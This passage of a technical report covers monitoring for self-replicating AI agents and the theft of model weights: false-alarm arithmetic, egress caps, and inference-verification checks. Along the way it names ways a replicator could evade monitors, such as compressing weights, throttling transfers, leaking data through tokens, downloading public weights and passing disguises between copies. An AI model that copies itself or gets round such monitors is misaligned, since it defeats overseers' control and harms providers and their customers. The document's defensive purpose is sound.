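Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning for intrusion detection to choose a narrow task and understand what each alarm means. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this can work. It looks for malicious code hidden in the third-party tools that AI agents call. The software decrypts the traffic on the agent's own machine and turns it into a list of events, which a small language model labels. The researchers trained this model on both attacks and harmless traffic, so it is a behavioural classifier, not a pure anomaly detector. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless records, each covering one tool call. Frontier language models given the raw traffic did far worse, misjudging 26.5% to 34.4% of the harmless tools.

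A cloud provider could not expect the same result, because ShieldNet's defender can read the encrypted traffic and match it to the tool call that produced it. The malicious code in the tests also acts every time the agent calls the tool. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would be too high at a provider's scale, since checking a million accounts daily would produce 8,000 false alarms a day. The larger models' poor results are also a reason for caution about giving raw network records to a chatbot.

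### Rules of permitted behaviour

With rules of permitted behaviour, the owner writes down what a machine or program may do and the monitor flags everything else. Forrest and colleagues describe an early version by Ko, Fink and Levitt, who wrote formal specifications of the operations that powerful Unix programs could perform. For a computing cluster, the rules might list the addresses each machine may contact, the programs that may open certain files and the amount of data that may leave in a day. A sensible owner first runs the monitor for a few weeks and adds the legitimate activity that the rules left out, before asking staff to respond to alarms.

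Rules of permitted behaviour largely close the semantic gap, because the owner has already decided what is acceptable. An alarm means that something broke a rule or that the list is out of date, and staff have a clear next step in both cases. The owner also doesn't need to anticipate the attack. The alarm on outside connections that Anthropic's test machines lacked would have been a rule of this kind.

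Rules of permitted behaviour miss any harmful activity that they allow. Yuan and colleagues criticise permission systems for agent tools because someone has to write a correct policy for each server in advance, and because malicious code that stays within the policy goes undetected. For example, a rule that simply allowed connections to Artifactory would not have flagged the route OpenAI's agents used to get out.

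False alarms come from legitimate change, such as a new software supplier or an emergency repair at night. A short list of permitted behaviour produces few of them in a quiet environment. In a busy one, the owner must either tolerate interruptions or keep adding exceptions, each of which lets an intruder do more without being flagged. Cohen noticed a related problem: cautious restrictions on sharing block some harmless activity, so they tend to make a system less and less usable until it is close to isolated. Near-isolation is roughly what the owner of a store of secret model weights wants, but it would hinder a research team's work.

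A public cloud provider can hardly write a list of permitted behaviour, because its customers pay to do almost anything legal with a computer. The list would have to permit renting 50 GPUs at midnight, sending hundreds of gigabytes to another company and running programs that restart themselves. A replicator on a rented machine could then carry out most of the steps of replicating without breaking a rule, at least until it started attacking other machines.

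Customers are better placed to write rules for their own servers. A bank that rents GPUs for one chatbot knows that those servers have no reason to contact unfamiliar addresses, and the provider could block such connections on request. The provider should prevent the account's everyday logins from changing these rules, or an agent that took over the account could edit them.

### One transfer in two places

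Suppose an agent copies a 119-gigabyte model, the size used in many of the Palisade runs, to an outside machine over an encrypted connection in one hour.

In a developer's secured cluster, the file contains the developer's own secret weights. The developer can store the hash of every weight file and check outgoing files before encryption, so an exact copy would match. A match is serious here because nobody outside should have the file. An agent could avoid a match by compressing the weights first, which would change the hash. An anomaly detector based only on file size might not flag the transfer, because training jobs routinely save and move files this large. One that also uses the destination would probably flag both this transfer and a researcher's first transfer of a large dataset to a new partner.

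A rule of permitted behaviour works better than known signatures or anomaly detection. If the developer requires approval for anything over one gigabyte that leaves the cluster, the alarm goes off about 30 seconds into the transfer, when less than 1% of the file has left. The rule works even if the agent compressed or renamed the file. An agent could still send small pieces over many days, so the limit has to cover totals as well as single transfers. A developer should build its monitor around this rule and add hashes as an extra check that takes little work.

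Suppose the same transfer goes from a customer's server on a public cloud to a machine at another provider. The cloud provider cannot read the encrypted file. Even if it could, it would most likely find a public model that many people have legally downloaded, so a signature match would be very little evidence of replication. The transfer also breaks none of the provider's rules.

That leaves anomaly detection, whose value depends on the account's history. A new account has none to compare with, and a large transfer looks normal from a company that moves models every week. If the server belongs to a small online shop and has never sent more than one gigabyte in a day, 119 gigabytes stands out. But the shop may just be moving its business to the other provider, since customers who leave tend to copy out everything at once. The provider should therefore treat the anomaly as a reason to check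 the account for other steps of replication, such as an unfamiliar login or a recent scan, and should not suspend the shop on this evidence alone. A rule that this server never sends more than one gigabyte a day would have made the case much clearer, but the shop's owner would have had to write it before the break-in.

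## Calculating how many alarms will be false

When the online shop's server sent out 119 gigabytes, the provider had to weigh a suspicious pattern against the fact that shops change providers far more often than they host replicators. Bayes' rule accounts for both by calculating a monitor's precision from the base rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

### Bayes' rule applied to alarms

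The monitor judges *N* observations, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*.

1. Replication events account for *b* × *N* of the observations. The monitor flags a share *d* of these, which gives *b* × *d* × *N* true alarms.
2. The other (1 − *b*) × *N* observations are harmless. The monitor flags a share *f* of these, which gives (1 − *b*) × *f* × *N* false alarms.
3. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

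precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Textbooks write this with conditional probabilities. If R means that an observation belongs to a replication event and A means that it raises an alarm, then *b* is P(R), *d* is P(A | R), *f* is P(A | not R) and precision is P(R | A), where the bar stands for "given".

When replication is rare, 1 − *b* is almost exactly 1, so at least half the alarms are true only if the false alarm rate *f* is no higher than about *b* × *d*. If one observation in a million belongs to a replicator, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand is about a thousand times above that limit. Improving the detection rate *d* can't compensate, because raising it from 50% to 100% only doubles the number of true alarms.

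People who estimate such probabilities by intuition tend to leave out *b*, and the name for this mistake is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what it means for computer security. The example is a site with a few dozen computers, which together write 1,000,000 log records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, then:

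precision = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.667

The article gives this as 66%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), an earlier version, gives it as "0.66%", a misprint. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision falls only to 58%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 2% even if the detector misses nothing.

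The first of these cases is hardly a burden. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, so the security officer gets two true alarms and one false one each day. But Axelsson acknowledges that the number of intrusions and the number of records in an event are both estimates.

Few detectors of the time met this standard. In Axelsson's review of published tests, the older statistical anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while a few other detectors came close to the standard. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, though rare exceptions had rates as low as 1 in 1,000.

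### A year at a cloud provider

This replication example uses invented figures only to show the scale of the problem. A cloud provider judges 1 million observations a day, or 365 million a year. One replication event happens each year and spans ten observations, so the base rate is about 1 in 36.5 million, about 730 times lower than in Axelsson's example. With a detection rate of 0.9, the monitor raises nine true alarms a year.

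With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the monitor raises 3,650 false alarms a year along with 9 true ones, so its precision is 9 / 3,659, or 0.25%. Reaching 71% precision requires a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 million, or about four false alarms a year. The table also shows the precision for base rates 100 times lower and 100 times higher.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a year | Precision at one event a century | Precision at one event a year | Precision at 100 events a year |
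|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,650 | 0.0025% | 0.25% | 20% |
| 1 in 1 million | 365 | 0.025% | 2.4% | 71% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 37 | 0.25% | 20% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 4 | 2.4% | 71% | 99.6% |

Even the 71% is somewhat too favorable, because all nine true alarms come from the same event and staff would presumably merge them into one case. If the four false alarms are unrelated, the team opens about five cases a year, of which one is real.

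Nobody knows which of the three precision columns is closest to the truth. None of the 2026 incidents was replication, so there is no count of past cases to extrapolate from. If there are 100 replication events a year, about one in five alarms from a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 will be real, and a provider could reasonably use the monitor as it is. If there is only one event a year, about one in 400 of its alarms will be real.

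The number of false alarms, by contrast, is nearly the same in all three columns, and the provider can measure it within weeks of switching the monitor on. It therefore makes more sense to set the threshold by how many false alarms the staff can handle, and to treat precision as a range, than to pick a base rate and design the monitor around it.

The base rate will change over time. If another company reports a replicator at large, replication is much more likely than usual over the next few days, and alarms that deserved little attention become credible. A provider can prepare by recording the weak alarms it did not act on, so that it can review them if such a report arrives.

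### Whether a low precision is tolerable

A monitor with 0.25% precision may still be useful, since 3,650 false alarms a year is only ten a day. Researchers have built a detector with a similar false alarm rate for a related problem. Intruders inside a company's network usually log in to one machine after another, which security engineers call lateral movement. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector for this on login records from the file-storage company Dropbox. The detector reconstructs chains of logins and flags those in which somebody switches to another user's credentials and then reaches a machine their own credentials couldn't access. It caught 309 of 327 attacks and raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or about nine a day. The best earlier detector raised nearly eight times as many when tuned to catch the same number of attacks.

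Ho and colleagues regard nine false alarms a day as manageable for a security team. However, they simulated 326 of the attacks in their test and added them to the records afterwards. The only attack that actually took place on the network was an exercise by Dropbox's red team, staff who attack the company to test its defences. Someone who read every alarm from those 13 months would have found one real case and 3,560 false ones. The detector is also meant for intruders who log in by hand, not for malware that spreads by itself, and an AI agent with a stolen key falls somewhere between the two.

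*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) argues for accepting false alarms. Its detector looks for malicious commands in attacks that use a machine's own legitimate tools, as a replicator also would. It produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected, which they later traced to the base rate. They decided against making it much stricter because they would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss a real attack.

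Axelsson expected alert fatigue even where there are few enough alarms to investigate them all. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

Both positions seem right about different uses of an alarm. Ten alarms a day at 0.25% precision would be fine for triggering an automatic check that takes few resources. They would be a terrible basis for suspending customers, because the provider would act on about 400 harmless observations for each one that belonged to a replicator. The right threshold therefore also depends on the resources an investigation takes and the harm a wrong suspension does.

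### Adding a second check

Suppose the provider passes every alarm from the first monitor to a second check, which confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. If the two make mistakes independently, the 3,650 false alarms fall to about 37 and the nine true alarms to about eight. Precision rises from 0.25% to 18%.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of replication by *d* / *f*. Before any alarm, the odds are about 1 to 36.5 million. The first monitor multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.00001, or 90,000, which brings them to about 1 to 400. The second check multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90, for final odds of about 1 to 4.5. Two fairly ordinary detectors can therefore perform as well as a single extraordinary one, but only if they are independent.

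In practice, the two checks' false alarms probably won't be independent. Suppose the first monitor looks for a large incoming transfer followed by a busy GPU, and the second check looks for a newly installed inference server. Perhaps only 1% of the provider's customers have installed one recently, but the customers who set off the first monitor are mostly people who have just downloaded a model, and many of them will have installed a server to run it. If the second check confirms 10% of the first monitor's 3,650 false alarms, 365 remain and precision is 2.2%. If it confirms half, 1,825 remain and precision is 0.44%, hardly better than with no second check.

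The provider therefore has to test the second check on the first monitor's false alarms. A test on randomly chosen accounts would give a misleadingly reassuring figure of 1%.

Engineers made the same mistake with backup software. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes the hope that two separately written programs, each failing once in 1,000 uses, would fail together only once in a million. In experiments, such programs' failures were quite strongly correlated, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Pairs of programs were still a lot more reliable on average than single ones, but far less reliable than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. In mathematical models the paper reviews, any remaining common influence, even receiving the same inputs, makes failures positively correlated.

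Littlewood and Strigini advise making each layer of a defence especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. For false alarms, this means choosing a second check that is good at clearing the harmless activity that sets off the first. For the monitor above, checking for a login from an unfamiliar address would probably be better than checking for a new server program, because a customer who launches a chatbot normally logs in from their usual address.

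A second check also loses true alarms, sometimes far more than one in ten. *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems* (Algaith, Elia and colleagues, 2017) tested nine configurations of four intrusion detectors against attacks on three web applications, then calculated how all 36 possible pairs would have performed. When both detectors had to agree to raise an alarm, the share of harmless activity they correctly left alone rose by about 10% on average, but the share of attacks they caught fell by about 60%. When either detector could raise the alarm, they caught a larger share of attacks but correctly left alone a smaller share of harmless activity.

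The 60% probably overstates what a careful designer would lose. One configuration caught no attacks, so the eight pairs that included it, out of 36, could catch nothing when both detectors had to agree. Pairs of different types, such as one detector that reads network traffic and one that reads database queries, did better than pairs of the same type. This fits with the overlapping false alarms of antivirus products.

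### Waiting for several signals

A monitor can also let evidence about one machine build up and raise an alarm only when there is enough of it. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, did this for network scanning, which is one of the steps of replication. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their connections fail, while ordinary visitors' connections mostly succeed. The method keeps a running score for each remote machine:

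1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each connection to a new address, multiply the score by the probability of that result for a scanner, divided by its probability for a harmless machine. The researchers assumed that 80% of a scanner's connections fail but only 20% of a harmless machine's do. A failure therefore multiplies the score by 4, and a success divides it by 4.
3. Stop when the score crosses one of two thresholds. The upper one, which means "scanner", is the desired detection rate divided by the tolerated false alarm rate. For 99% and 1%, this is 99. The lower one, which means "harmless", is (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.01.

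Three failures in a row give a score of 64, and a fourth gives 256, which crosses the upper threshold. In tests on one day of traffic from each of two research laboratories, the method typically identified scanners after four or five connections. The detector already in use at those sites required 20 connections.

The tolerated false alarm rate of 1% applies to each remote machine and would be far too high for a cloud provider. But lowering it delays detection only slightly, because each failure multiplies the score. For a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 99,000, which nine failures in a row are enough to reach. A rate of 1 in 100 million requires 14. A replicator that scans thousands of addresses would produce 14 failures within seconds. The other steps of replication provide less evidence. A copy arrives once and its server starts once, so there may be only a handful of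 signals to multiply.

The multiplication again assumes that the outcome of each connection is independent of the others. Jung and colleagues point out that a scanner whose connections alternate exactly between failure and success would move the score up and down forever without a decision. More often, one failure makes another more likely, and the score then reaches a threshold sooner than the evidence justifies. In their own tests, the method raised no false alarms at one laboratory but wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless machines at the other. Of those 33, 29 were web crawlers, which visit sites to index them, or proxies, which pass on the traffic of many users. Waiting longer would not have cleared most of them, because a crawler that follows outdated links will keep failing to connect.

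Economists and information-systems researchers ask instead how long to wait after an alarm before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a problem of minimising cost over time. Acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, but ignoring every alarm defeats the purpose of having a detector. The optimal waiting time is difficult to apply in many situations, so the paper also derives a "myopic" policy, which is simpler because it does not plan ahead. In simulations, this policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than several common rules, including "m-strike" rules, under which the operator acts after a fixed number of alarms.

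A follow-up, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), compared waiting with adjusting the detector and found that adjustment reduced costs significantly. A provider should probably try improving a noisy monitor's settings before writing elaborate rules about when to trust its alarms.

Both papers model hackers among a population of users, and their results may not apply to an AI that copies itself. Each hour of waiting may add another machine to find and clean, so the harm from delay grows faster with a replicator than with a single intruder.

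### Repeated chances to catch a spreading replicator

The main reason to be less pessimistic is that the monitor needs to detect only one copy, and it gets another chance each time the replicator spreads. If it has a 30% chance of detecting each copy and detections are independent, the probability of missing seven copies is 0.7^7, or about 8%, so the probability of detecting at least one is about 92%.

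This lets the operator choose a much stricter threshold than the yearly example assumed. Suppose that lowering the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.3 would cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. The ten observations of the yearly event would still give a 97% chance of at least one alarm, and false alarms would drop from 3,650 a year to about 37. Testing would have to show whether a real monitor could make this trade, but a designer who insists on catching each copy at the first opportunity is probably accepting too many false alarms.

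The reply's weakness is again that it assumes independence. Littlewood and Strigini mention the standard objection to duplicate defences, that an attacker who can defeat one can also defeat an identical second one. Similarly, a monitor that misses one copy because the copy throttles its transfers will miss every other copy that does the same. Suppose half of all replicators hide well enough that the monitor never detects them, while the other half have a 60% chance of detection per copy. The average chance per copy is still 30%, but the monitor will have caught only about 50% of replicators after seven copies, and no more than that after 70.

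The laboratory evidence suggests that real copies would fall between identical and independent. The Palisade agents varied their methods, and the rented chain crossed three companies, each of which would have had its own monitor. But all copies of one model share its tendencies, and a replicator that keeps notes could pass a successful disguise to the next copy.

Even if the chances of detecting each copy are independent, a first alarm at the seventh copy comes late. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) notes that simple scanning worms have infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within minutes. AI agents have been slower so far. If the first Palisade machine and every copy had each made one new copy per round, at the pace of the rented chain, there would have been seven copies after 2 hours and 41 minutes. At the Toronto worm's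 average of one new copy every eight hours, seven would take more than two days. An alarm on the seventh copy leaves seven machines to clean instead of one, and the monitor may have identified only one of them. A 30% chance of detection at the first copy is therefore worth more than a 30% chance at the seventh. Designers choosing between two monitors should compare how many copies exist at the first alarm, as well as how many replicators each monitor eventually catches.

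### Checking a claimed false alarm rate

Before a buyer relies on a vendor's false alarm rate, the buyer should ask what the vendor divided by what. Erbacher found published papers that used the term for at least four different quantities. For the monitor with 3,650 false alarms and nine true ones, they would give these results:

- false alarms as a share of harmless observations, the definition that Bayes' rule needs: 0.001%
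- false alarms as a share of all alarms: 99.75%
- missed replication observations as a share of all replication observations: 10%
- the average of the first and third figures: about 5%

Accuracy, the share of all observations that a detector labels correctly, is an even worse measure, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.999997% accurate in the yearly example.

The rates also depend on what is counted. Ho and colleagues' 3,560 false alarms are 0.12% of the 2.94 million logins left after they filtered out routine traffic such as print jobs, but only about 5 in a million of the 713.6 million logins before filtering. Staff get nine false alarms a day either way. The 94.5% detection rate is a share of attacks, each of which may involve many logins. Bayes' rule requires the detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate to use the same unit, so 94.5% and 0.12% can't go into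 the formula as they stand.

Precision measured in a test also does not predict precision in deployment, because test data usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real data. Erbacher cites one data set that was 40% attacks. On such data, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate has a precision of 98%. The same detector would raise 3.65 million false alarms and nine true ones a year at the cloud provider.

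When the definition is clear, the buyer can test the false-alarm rate on harmless activity. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent harmless observations raise no alarm is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *f* is about 3. So after *n* harmless observations without an alarm, the buyer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects not seen in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

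For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the test needs 300,000 observations, which the provider collects in about seven hours. For 1 in 100 million, it needs 300 million observations, or 300 days of data without a false alarm. Even a monitor whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100 million will raise three false alarms on average in that time, and has only a 5% chance of raising none. To have about a three in four chance of raising none, its true rate would have to be ten times lower than the claimed rate. A single false alarm extends the test to about 474 days.

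A small test can't support such a claim, however good its result. In Algaith and colleagues' experiment, one detector with customised rules wrongly flagged none of the 222 harmless actions across the three applications. The upper bound on its false alarm rate is 3/222, or 1.4%, so a million observations a day could produce about 13,500 false alarms.

Harmless observations are also not independent. Ho and colleagues traced about 920 of Hopper's false alarms to a single script that administrators ran to set up laptops for new owners. If nobody had run that script during a test, the test would have greatly understated Hopper's false alarm rate. Similarly, seven hours of weekday data include no weekend backups. The tester should therefore collect data over at least a few full cycles of the provider's operations, even where the formula requires less.

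Strictly speaking, a provider that changes its monitor during the 300 days has to start counting again, and its customers will also have adopted new software in that time. Ten providers of the same size running the same monitor could collect the data in 30 days, which seems the only practical way to test a false-alarm rate this low. Measuring the detection rate requires separate drills in which testers launch replicators on purpose, because harmless data contain no replicators to detect.

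## Detecting the copying of model weights

The time it takes to copy a model is the size of its weights divided by the speed of the connection. File sizes are usually in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The 119 gigabytes that the Palisade agents moved are therefore 952 gigabits, which take 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes, to copy at 1 gigabit per second.

| Size of the weights | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
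|---|---|---|---|
| 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 12 hours | 5 days |
| 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 11 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 93 days |

A model with a large part of its weights missing won't run, so a defender can still prevent replication by stopping the transfer late. The slower speeds help only if somebody notices in time. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant's figure of 10 days for the median time to detect an intrusion. At 10 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte model would be fully copied in nine days. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. At 1 megabit per second, a defender who took 10 or 12 days would still have more than 80 days left to stop the transfer.

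*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compressing the weights before sending them reduces how long a speed limit can delay the copying. Developers should therefore leave a wide margin when they set the limit.

### Limiting what leaves a developer's cluster

A developer can impose a limit like this on the machines that hold its secret weights. The defence has four steps:

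1. **Keep the weights on few machines.** RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed more than 30 experts about securing weights, treats this as a precondition for most other controls. One forgotten copy on a badly protected server can make the rest pointless. RAND also wants staff to use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. This is feasible because most work with a model does not require free access to the whole file.
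2. **Permit few destinations.** A training cluster might send data only to a log store and a backup site. For servers that answer customers, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, recommend letting a message out only if it matches a request that came in.
3. **Cap the total egress.** RAND recommends enforcing the cap in hardware at its higher security levels, where it no longer trusts software alone. An intruder with administrator rights could simply raise a software limit.
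4. **Raise an alarm on any excess.** The alarm threshold should be below the cap, so that staff hear of a problem before the cap is the only thing slowing it down.

The cap on outgoing data has to cover the whole cluster. If 10,000 servers may each send 1 megabit per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

Suppose a research cluster normally sends out 5 gigabytes a day. The developer sets an alarm at 6 gigabytes and caps daily outbound traffic at 10, an average of about 1 megabit per second. An agent that copies weights as fast as the cap allows sets off the alarm on the first day, after sending out at most 5 gigabytes, or 0.5% of a 1-terabyte model. An agent that stays below the alarm threshold can add only 1 gigabyte a day to the normal traffic, so it needs 1,000 days to copy the model. The gap between normal traffic and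 the alarm threshold therefore matters more than the cap, but the gap can only be narrow if normal traffic is steady. If normal traffic varied between 2 and 8 gigabytes a day, an alarm at 6 would often go off when no weights were being copied.

Backups are a weak point. Rinberg and colleagues note that an intruder could copy encrypted weights from a backup service and would then need only the key from the main system. A key is typically only a few dozen bytes, too small for any cap on data volume to stop. The backup site needs its own cap and alarm, and the keys need separate protection.

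### What developers and RAND have said about such limits

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights, security systems can block the traffic. These are among more than 100 security controls, which also include requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and restricting which programs can run on company devices. Anthropic expected the bandwidth limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before detection, which implies that they were not yet that low. It published no false-alarm figures, and it didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how much time they allow for detecting a theft.

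These measures mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. An agent that copied its own weights from inside the company would be more like an insider, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its protection against sophisticated insiders. It also reported that setting the limits had a useful side effect, because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. Any developer would need to know this to keep false alarms down.

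RAND grades security from Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Level 5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It places centralised storage of weights at Level 2, protection against insiders at Level 3 and hardware limits on output at Level 4. At Level 5, weights not in production use stay on a network with no connection to the outside world.

In 2024 RAND considered Level 5 out of reach. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers can now build data centres to that standard with proven technology, including data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. These data centres would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, not as a general replacement for commercial data centres.

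Some of RAND's experts called limiting outgoing data an extremely useful measure that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work. They may have had different machines in mind. A cluster that only trains models or stores weights has little reason to send out much data, but a server that answers customers needs a cap high enough to serve them. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a company serves a 1-terabyte model and sends out about a terabyte a day. An intruder who could use all that traffic could copy out the weights in a day without exceeding the cap.

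### Checking that answers came from the model

Rinberg and colleagues try to close this gap by checking whether a server's answers match what the model should have produced. They consider an intruder who controls the server and leaks weights inside ordinary-looking answers.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. The check works as follows:

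1. A separate system records every request, answer and seed in a log that an intruder cannot alter unnoticed.
2. A trusted server selects some of the answers at random and runs them through its own copy of the model with the recorded seeds.
3. The trusted server estimates how likely it is that an honest server would have chosen each token. Honest servers also differ occasionally, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, so the check accepts more than one token when the choice was close.
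4. Security staff investigate answers that deviate too much.

The trusted server can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is typically several times more efficient than writing it. The server also needs to check only a sample of the answers. If 1% of answers contain leaked data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

The check guarantees a limit on how fast an intruder can leak data without any token being flagged, because the intruder can use only tokens that the check accepts. A position where the check accepts *k* tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden information, which is zero when it accepts only one token. The sum of these limits over all positions is an upper bound on the leak, whatever technique the intruder uses.

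This holds only if the trusted server and the logs are sound, the intruder can neither predict which answers will be checked nor influence the seeds, and nothing leaks by another route, such as the timing of messages. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude the case in which a model gives away its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted server would then produce the same answer and the check would find no difference.

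They tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited undetected leakage to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible, a slowdown of more than 200 times. The terabyte that could have left in about a day would take over 200 days. That delay may be long enough to make a stolen model commercially worthless, but an outdated model can still replicate, so the delay is useful mainly because it gives staff time to find the intruder.

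The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻² (1 in 100), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (1 in 10,000). Both figures are per token. If false alarms were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens, the maximum length in the tests, would contain at least one false alarm about 5% of the time at the lower rate and more than 99% of the time at the higher one. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open how to combine the results for single tokens into an alarm about a server or a customer.

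The follow-up study *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) showed how much that choice matters. It tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method labels "dangerous". This rule raised an alarm on 98% to 100% of harmless sequences of 250 answers and missed the simpler of two simulated attacks entirely.

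Their own method judges each answer as a whole and accumulates evidence across answers, much like the running score for detecting network scanners. They first measure how often honest answers deviate, and by how much. The score starts at 1, rises after an answer that deviates more than expected and falls after one that does not. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The mathematics limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. The method raised no false alarms in the tests, and it detected the simpler attack in all 1,000 simulated sequences for each model, usually within 6 to 14 answers.

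The 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to one continuously running monitor, so a developer that monitors 1,000 servers separately could expect up to ten false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that customers' requests and the serving software stay similar to those used for the initial measurements. A company that updates its software every week may have to repeat the measurements weekly, and after each repeat the monitor again has up to a 1% chance of a false alarm.

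The method missed some of the slowest leaks. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a better-informed intruder within 250 answers, even at the fastest speed tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that speed, and at roughly four bytes of text per token, an intruder who controlled every answer from a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day would need almost three years to leak a terabyte of weights. But the intruder could leak a password or an encryption key within a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates may be slow enough to protect against bulk theft of weights but not against the theft of small secrets.

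### Why the method fails for open weights

All these defences depend on the weights being secret, so they do not work for an open-weight model. RAND excludes such models from its recommendations because securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

A cap strict enough to help would also be unacceptable to cloud customers. A provider would have to limit each customer to half a megabit per second to make copying a 54-gigabyte model take 10 days. That is too slow for an ordinary video call, and these customers rent some of the most powerful computers on the market.

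Even a strict cap on outgoing data would miss a replicator that downloads fresh weights from a public library, as some of the Palisade agents did. The provider of the new machine could limit incoming data instead, but that would mostly hinder developers who are trying out a new model.

Downloading model weights is weak evidence of replication, since a student, a bank and a replicator can all download the same file. Suppose that one in 200 of a provider's harmless accounts downloads a large model on a given day, and that every replicator does. A download then multiplies the odds of replication by 200. In the earlier example of one replication event a year, the odds rise from 1 in 36.5 million to about 1 in 180,000. An alarm on every download would therefore be useless, but the provider should record downloads and combine them with other signs.

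### Matching file fingerprints

A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a more precise test than its size, but it identifies only exact copies. A developer can detect copies with small changes by hashing the file in blocks. With blocks of 1 megabyte, a 119-gigabyte file has 119,000 hashes, and changing one byte affects only one of them. This method does not help if someone compresses or encrypts the file, stores its numbers at a different precision or trains the model further, because most or all of the blocks then change.

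Engineers convert and retrain models every day, so fingerprints would miss many innocent copies as well as stolen ones. A monitor that treated every unknown model file as suspicious would raise an alarm whenever a customer adapted a public model.

A watermark is a hidden mark in a model's weights that can survive some changes to the file. Brown and colleagues found that watermarks require few resources and are reasonably robust. They are meant for tracing a stolen model once an investigator has a copy. A network operator cannot look for them in encrypted traffic.

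Fingerprints are more useful for confirming that a file is what it should be. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that developers keep a tamper-evident ledger of the hash of every saved model version. Whenever a server loads a model, it calculates the hash and checks it against the ledger. Other systems keep their own records of the hashes they have encountered, so an intruder trying to falsify the ledger would have to break into many systems at once. They propose the ledger to protect the integrity of logs and models, but a developer could also use it to recognise transfers it has approved.

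### Registering legitimate transfers in advance

Most large transfers of weights are somebody's job. Whether they cause false alarms depends on where the monitor runs.

| Legitimate job | In a developer's secured cluster | At a public cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A large excess at a regular time, if the backup site is outside the cluster | Very common, often every night |
| Release of a new model | Many times the daily limit, on a date that staff know in advance | Many customers download the same model in the same week |
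| Move between regions | Rare, and usually planned well ahead | Common, and similar to a replicator's jump to another country |
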